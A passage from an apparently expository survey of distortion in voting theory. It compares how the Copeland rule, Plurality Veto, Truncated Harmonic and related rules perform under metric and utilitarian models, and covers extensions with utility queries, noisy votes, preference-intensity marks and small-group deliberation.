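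An uncovered candidate reaches the best one in at most two majority votes, so using this bound twice with p = 1/2 shows that every rule that chooses from the uncovered set has a distortion of at most

$$\left(\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}+1\right)^2.$$

The bound is 361 for γ = 0.1, 9 for γ = 0.5 and 1.5 for γ = 0.9. At γ ≈ 0.62 it falls to 5, the Copeland rule's factor for distances.

When utilities do not come from distances, the product of two one-step bounds is exact for the Copeland rule, whereas with distances it overstates the true factor. An election with γ = 0.5 shows how both steps can be as bad as possible.

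| Share of voters | Ranking | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | B, A, C | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The first half of the voters value B and C equally once they include the average utilities, and the second half value A and C equally. A therefore ties with C, and C ties with B, but B's social welfare is nine times A's. Unequal thresholds like those of the golden-ratio set would only raise the guaranteed factor in this model.

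In the election with W, public spirit changes how voters rank the candidates. With γ = 0.1, A's supporters value W at 0.01 but B at 0.033, because B's average utility is 0.33. They would therefore rank B above W, and W would lose its majorities. Voters keep ranking W second only if their utility for W is high enough that A's social welfare is at most 1/γ times W's, or ten times here.

Plurality's distortion is m(1 − γ)/γ + 1 in this model. The Copeland rule does better only when there are more than 4/γ candidates (more than 40 for γ = 0.1). Flanigan and colleagues also show that the Copeland rule's bound rises by only a constant factor even if nearly half the voters have no public spirit. A weakness of the model is that voters need some idea of how much each candidate matters to other people, although the bounds worsen gradually if their estimates are wrong.

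### A few questions about numbers

Voters could also report some of their utilities. Suppose each voter ranks the candidates and states a utility only for their favourite, and the rule elects the candidate whose first-place voters report the highest total. No candidate's social welfare can exceed the sum of all reports, and the winner's first-place voters account for at least 1/m of that sum. So the distortion is at most m, even if each voter's utilities don't have to add up to one.

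More questions reduce the distortion further. According to Shah, a 2025 result by Ebadian and Shah gives a distortion of order m^(1/q) with q questions per voter, when there are at least as many voters as candidates. Two questions therefore reduce it to order √m, the lowest order that a lottery can achieve with rankings alone. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) proves that order (log m)² questions per voter are enough for a distortion that does not grow with m. A binary search through a voter's ranking finds how many candidates are worth at least half as much as the favourite, and further searches do the same for a quarter, an eighth and so on. With 100 candidates, this takes up to about 50 questions, which is still half as many as asking for every utility.

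An easier question to ask voters is which candidates are worth at least some fixed amount to them. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) shows that if voters answer this for t amounts, no deterministic rule can have a distortion below order m^(1/t). This bound holds for committees of up to half the candidates, including a single winner.

### Rules that work in both models

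If nobody knows whether voters' preferences come from distances, a rule should do well in either case. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah remove candidates with few first places and then run Plurality Veto on the rest. With a cutoff of n/(3m) first places, each remaining candidate has a social welfare of at least n/(3m²), so the distortion for utilities is at most 3m². For distances, removing these candidates makes the best available social cost at most four times higher. Plurality Veto chooses a candidate with at most three times that cost, so the distortion is at most 12. A lower cutoff removes fewer candidates and brings this bound close to 9, but it weakens the bound for utilities.

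Other rules can replace Plurality Veto in the second stage. Electing a Copeland winner among the remaining candidates gives a factor of at most 20 for distances, so the uncovered set can still be useful if candidates with little first-choice support are removed first. However, this rule may fail to elect a Condorcet winner like W.

The randomized rule Truncated Harmonic usually elects the Plurality Veto winner. With a small probability, it instead elects a candidate whom a randomly chosen voter ranks above that winner, with higher chances for those nearer the top of the voter's ballot.

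| Rule | Worst factor for distances | Worst factor for utilities that add up to one |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m² |
| Copeland rule | 5 | unbounded |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | unbounded |
| Plurality Veto after removing weak candidates | just above 9 | order m² |
| Random voter's favourite | below 3 | order m^1.5 |
| Harmonic Rule | unbounded | order √(m log m) |
| Truncated Harmonic | just above 3 | order √m log m |

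A deterministic rule can't have the best possible factor in both models. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah prove that any deterministic rule with a factor of 3 for distances has a factor of at least order m^2.5 for utilities. Their proof uses another election in which everyone has the same second choice.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that the conflict largely disappears if voters make random errors when they rank candidates of similar value. With these errors, the Copeland rule's factor for utilities no longer depends on the number of candidates, and the paper calls the rule close to the "best of both distortion worlds". In the election with W, voters hardly distinguish W from the candidates below it, so they would often rank those candidates above W, and W would lose its majorities.

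When candidates arrive one at a time and the group can't go back to earlier ones, no single rule is known to do well for both distances and utilities. Ghasemi and colleagues use the golden-ratio set for distances and the Harmonic Rule for utilities. The Harmonic Rule keeps its guarantee because a new candidate never raises the probability of an existing one. A deterministic rule does much worse, with a factor of about 2mn/3 for utilities if there are enough candidates.

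### Adding up utilities across people

Social cost and social welfare both assume that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could establish such a comparison, and Kenneth Arrow built his 1951 theory of social choice without it. If we multiply all of one voter's utilities by ten, that voter still ranks the candidates the same way and makes the same choices between lotteries, but the candidate with the highest total may change. The "best" candidate can therefore depend on how we scale each voter's utilities, which we can't infer from the voters' behaviour.

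Making every voter's utilities add up to one settles the scale by convention, with the odd effect that a new candidate can reverse the order of two others. Suppose voter 1 has utility 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and voter 2 has 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B. A has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.96. Then a third candidate enters, worth as much to voter 1 as A and B together and nothing to voter 2. Voter 1's utilities for A and B shrink to 0.3 and 0.2, and B now leads A by 0.76 to 0.74, although neither voter's feelings about A and B have changed.

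The convention also rules out cases where a decision affects a minority much more than everyone else. Flanigan and colleagues consider such cases realistic, which is one reason they avoid the convention.

On the other side, John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both make consistent choices between lotteries, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so it doesn't fully answer Robbins. But public decisions often require comparing different people's utilities. A town that builds a wheelchair ramp judges that the ramp matters more to the people who need it than the cost does to other taxpayers. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah defend the sum-to-one convention as fair because it gives every voter the same total weight and keeps the relative strength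 of each voter's preferences.

The objection applies to the guarantees more than to the rules, because the rules use only ballots. For distances, Cai and colleagues similarly argue that a guarantee for every possible metric is mainly evidence that a rule does not behave unreasonably, and that it can be useful even if no metric describes the voters accurately. This defence is weaker when the choice of model reverses the ranking of two rules, as it does for plurality and the Copeland rule. Someone who accepts neither model cannot use distortion to choose between the two rules, but can still note that two thirds of the voters prefer W to any given rival.

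Ranking candidates by the product of the voters' utilities does not require comparing one voter's utility with another's, since multiplying one voter's utilities by ten multiplies every candidate's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product is zero for any candidate who gives even one voter zero utility, so it is more useful for comparing lotteries or divisions of a budget than for choosing a single winner.

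## Noisy votes, strength of preference and deliberation

In the line election where an uncovered candidate has five times the lowest social cost, half the voters are midway between B and C, and all rank C first. They hardly care which of the two wins, but their votes count as much as anyone else's. An uncovered candidate's worst case should therefore improve if weak preferences count for less, either because voters make mistakes or because the ballot is different.

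### Voters who sometimes err

A voter who is almost indifferent between two candidates may rank them in either order. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add such mistakes to the metric model. In their main example, voter v ranks A above B with probability

$$\frac{d(v,B)^\theta}{d(v,A)^\theta+d(v,B)^\theta},$$

where θ > 1 measures how reliable voters are. A voter who is twice as far from B as from A ranks them in the wrong order 20% of the time if θ = 2 and 6% of the time if θ = 4. An equidistant voter tosses a coin. Voters err independently, so in a large electorate the vote shares are close to their expected values.

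Noise lowers the worst-case ratio of social costs because the voters who raise it most are also the most likely to err. Suppose B and W are one unit apart. Without noise, W can tie when half the voters are at B and half are at the midpoint, and its social cost is then three times B's. With noise, the midpoint voters split evenly, so W gets only a quarter of the votes. For W to tie again, those voters must be closer to W, which lowers W's social cost and raises B's. With θ = 2, the worst arrangement puts 58.6% of the voters 0.707 units from B, where 85% of them rank W first, and the rest at B. The average distance is then 0.414 to B and 0.586 to W, so W's social cost is only 1.41 times B's.

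An uncovered candidate reaches the optimum in at most two such steps, so its factor is at most the square of the one-step factor.

| θ | One step | Copeland rule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 3.39 |

The bound rises slightly when θ falls below 2, because voters who are far from both candidates then vote almost at random and give the worse candidate extra support. It also rises toward nine as θ grows large, the same overestimate that squaring gives without noise. Goyal and Sarmasarkar set up an optimization problem that could tighten the bound, but they have not solved it.

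For the golden-ratio set, the bound is either the one-step factor for a share of 38.2% or the product of that factor and the one for 61.8%, whichever is larger. With θ = 2, this set does worse than the Copeland rule. If 44.8% of the voters are 0.707 units from B and the rest are at B, W gets 38.2% of the votes and so belongs to the set, but its social cost is 2.16 times that of B. Unequal thresholds help by lowering the two-step bound, which is already low with this much noise.

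Rules that rely on first choices can do much worse with noise. Suppose all voters are 0.1 units from B and 0.9 units from 100 other candidates, who are all at the same point. With θ = 2, each of these candidates beats B on about 1% of the ballots, but one of them is ranked first on 55%. Choosing a random voter's favourite then has 5.4 times the minimum expected cost, although its factor without noise is below 3. Any rule that chooses from the uncovered set elects B. Plurality Veto's factor also grows with the number of candidates m, at least in proportion to m^(1/(θ+1)).

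Goyal and Sarmasarkar cite studies of national elections in Europe as evidence that votes are partly random. The specific link between mistakes and the ratio of distances is an assumption, and they concede that the order of two candidates may in practice depend on who else is standing. The assumption that errors are independent may be more doubtful. If a misleading campaign pushes many voters in the same direction, their mistakes don't average out.

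### Ballots that mark strong preferences

Voters could also report how strong their preferences are. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) study rankings in which a voter can mark the gap between two consecutive candidates. For a threshold α between 0 and 1, the voter marks the gap if the nearer candidate is at most α times as far away as the next one. With α = 1/2, a mark means the next candidate is at least twice as far away.

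Suppose there are two candidates, X at 0 and W at 1, and two voters. One voter ranks X first and marks the gap, and the other ranks W first and doesn't. In the worst case for W, the voters are at 0 and 1/2, and W has three times the social cost of X. In the worst case for X, they are at 1/3 and 2, and X has only 1.4 times the social cost of W. X is therefore the safer choice, but a voting rule that ignores the marks can't tell the candidates apart. Ignoring them can raise the worst-case ratio by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.14. With ten candidates, this factor is at least 2.83.

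Abbaszadeh and colleagues propose a rule that generalizes Plurality Matching. Each voter divides one point among the candidates above their first mark, instead of giving it all to their favourite. The rule elects a candidate A for whom every voter's point can be paired with points that went to candidates the voter likes no more than A. If every voter's first mark comes after their second candidate and α = 1/2, the best split is 60% for the first candidate and 40% for the second.

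Let B be the optimum. By the argument for Plurality Matching, A's extra cost is at most the sum, over all voters, of the distances from B to the candidates the voter gave points to, weighted by how the voter split the points. There are three cases for a voter v.

- If B is first, 40% of the point went to a candidate at most 3d(v, B) from B, which adds 1.2d(v, B).
- If B is second, 60% went to a candidate at most 2d(v, B) from B, which also adds 1.2d(v, B).
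- If B is below the mark, the whole point went to candidates at most half as far from v as B is, which adds at most 1.5d(v, B).

A's social cost is therefore at most 2.5 times B's. The bound rises to 2.65 if some voters' first mark comes only after their third candidate, and to 2.86 if it comes after the fourth.

Late marks matter because voters compare only neighbouring candidates on the ballot, so a long run of unmarked gaps can hide a strong preference. Suppose two voters submit opposite rankings of ten candidates without any marks. One may be equally far from all ten, while the other's distance almost doubles five times in a row. No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 2.88 in this case. For any number of candidates, the lower bound is at least 1 + 2α.

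No rule that chooses from the uncovered set of the majority tournament can benefit from the marks in this way. In the earlier race where 51 of 101 voters slightly prefer W and the other 50 stand at X, the 50 would mark their preference and the 51 would not. W is still the only uncovered candidate, with 2.96 times the social cost of X. Such rules therefore have a factor of at least 3 even with marks, and the Copeland rule, which ignores the marks, still has a factor of 5. Only a tournament that gives marked preferences more weight could improve on this.

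These results assume that voters mark every gap that meets the threshold. If marking is voluntary, the best factor is 3 again, because it's possible that no voter marks anything. Abbaszadeh and colleagues argue that early marks are likely, since people tend to sort options into a few good ones and many bad ones, but they offer no data. It also seems optimistic to expect all voters to apply the same threshold to distances they can't measure.

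### Small groups that talk

Voters might reveal the strength of their preferences in conversation, without having to report it on the ballot. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models random groups of k voters who discuss two candidates at a time. Each group reports the candidate with the smaller total distance to its members, so a nearly indifferent voter gives way to one with a strong preference. A candidate beats another if it wins in at least half of the groups, and the Copeland rule picks the winner.

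The groups have to compare pairs of candidates, because if each group names only its overall favourite, the factor can still be close to 3 for any fixed group size. The example in which a random voter's favourite has almost three times the optimal social cost also works here, with one candidate for each group instead of one for each voter.

With groups of two, any rule that chooses from the uncovered set of the new tournament has a factor of exactly 3 + √2, or about 4.41. An example that reaches this factor has candidates W at 0, X at 1 and Y at 2, with 70.7% of the voters at X and 29.3% at Y. Half of all pairs consist of two voters at X, who are equally far from W and Y and may choose W. The other pairs include someone at Y and may choose Y over X. So W beats Y, Y beats X, and W has 4.41 times the social cost of X. In individual votes, X would beat Y by 70.7% to 29.3%, so reporting only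 the pairs' choices can lose information. With groups of three, the factor is at most 2.78, which is below the best possible factor for any deterministic rule that uses rankings alone. As the group size k grows, the factor approaches 1, with an excess of order 1/k.

### Pairing voters who disagree

Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, keep the individual votes and add the conversations to them. For every two candidates A and B, the protocol works as follows:

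1. Pair as many voters as possible who disagree about A and B.
2. Each pair reports the candidate with the smaller total distance to the two of them.
3. A's score is the number of voters who prefer A, plus w times the number of pairs that chose A. B's score works the same way.
4. Divide both scores by their sum.

The resulting numbers replace the vote shares in the definition of the λ-weighted uncovered set. This set is still never empty, because the proof uses only the fact that the two numbers for each pair of candidates add up to one.

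With two candidates and w = 1, the candidate with the higher score has at most twice the minimum social cost. For candidates A and B at distance D, let s be A's score divided by n. Two voters who together chose A have distances to B that sum to at least D, and any other supporter of A is at least D/2 from B. Therefore SC(B) ≥ snD/2. A's social cost exceeds B's by at most D for each of the remaining (1 − s)n voters. This gives the lemma on vote shares with s in place of p, so A's social cost is at most 2/s − 1 times B's. A winner always has s ≥ 2/3, because a candidate with only a third of the votes has to win every pair just to tie, so this factor is at most 2.

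No deterministic rule that uses votes and conversations between pairs can do better. Suppose two voters prefer A and a third prefers B, and when they talk in pairs, the third persuades either of the others to choose B. If the rule elects A, the first two may be midway between the candidates and the third at B. If it elects B, the first two may be at A and the third at B, in which case both conversations are ties. Either way, the winner has twice the social cost of the loser.

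For more candidates, the Copeland rule with w = 1 has a factor of exactly 4. Munagala and colleagues lower the factor to 3 by setting λ = (3 − √3)/2 ≈ 0.634 and w = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732, which makes the set's two thresholds about 36.6% and 63.4%.

In the line election with a factor of five, when the voters midway between B and C talk to voters who stand at B, every pair chooses B. C's number against B is then 36.6%, well short of the required 63.4%, so A no longer qualifies through C. In the worst case that remains, B is midway between A and C, with half the voters at B and half at C. All the relevant ties can be broken in A's favor, and A has three times the social cost of B. Two other kinds of election also reach a factor of 3 with these parameters, and any other choice of λ and w raises the factor for at least one of the three.

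| What the tournament uses | Rule | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | Copeland | 5 |
| Individual votes | Golden-ratio set | 4.24 |
| Choices of all pairs of voters | Copeland | 4.41 |
| Votes and opposing pairs, w = 1 | Copeland | 4 |
| Votes and opposing pairs, w = 0.732 | Weighted uncovered set, λ = 0.634 | 3 |
| Choices of all groups of three | Copeland | at most 2.78 |

Plurality Veto also achieves a factor of 3, and its voters don't need to talk to each other, but pairing requires less of each voter. A random sample of voters for each pair of candidates is enough for a factor close to 3, and in a large electorate almost nobody has to compare more than one pair or have more than one conversation.

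### Do people deliberate this way?

There is more evidence for keeping groups small than for the assumption that a pair settles on the candidate with the smaller total distance. In support of small groups, Goel and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people began to conform to the others in groups of around five, and organizational research that found less candid discussion in groups of more than eight. The only argument for the assumption about pairs is that someone who cares a lot can persuade someone who is indifferent. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that some people are more persuasive than others whatever their opinion, and that many take their cues from a party.

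They also analyse a less demanding model, in which a group chooses at random but members with stronger preferences are more likely to prevail. The factor is at most 3.35 for groups of two, 2.31 for groups of three and 1.91 for groups of four. If the influence of strong preferences grows only with the square root of their strength, the bound for groups of three is 2.98, and for large groups it approaches 2 instead of 1. The benefit therefore depends on how much conversation favours those who care most, which an experiment could measure.

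Both papers also assume that talking doesn't change people's preferences. Munagala and colleagues defend this by pointing out that only a small sample needs to talk, so the preferences of a large electorate would stay the same even if the participants changed their minds. That defence doesn't cover a participant who changes their mind during the conversation, because the pair's choice would then no longer reflect the distances that determine the social cost.
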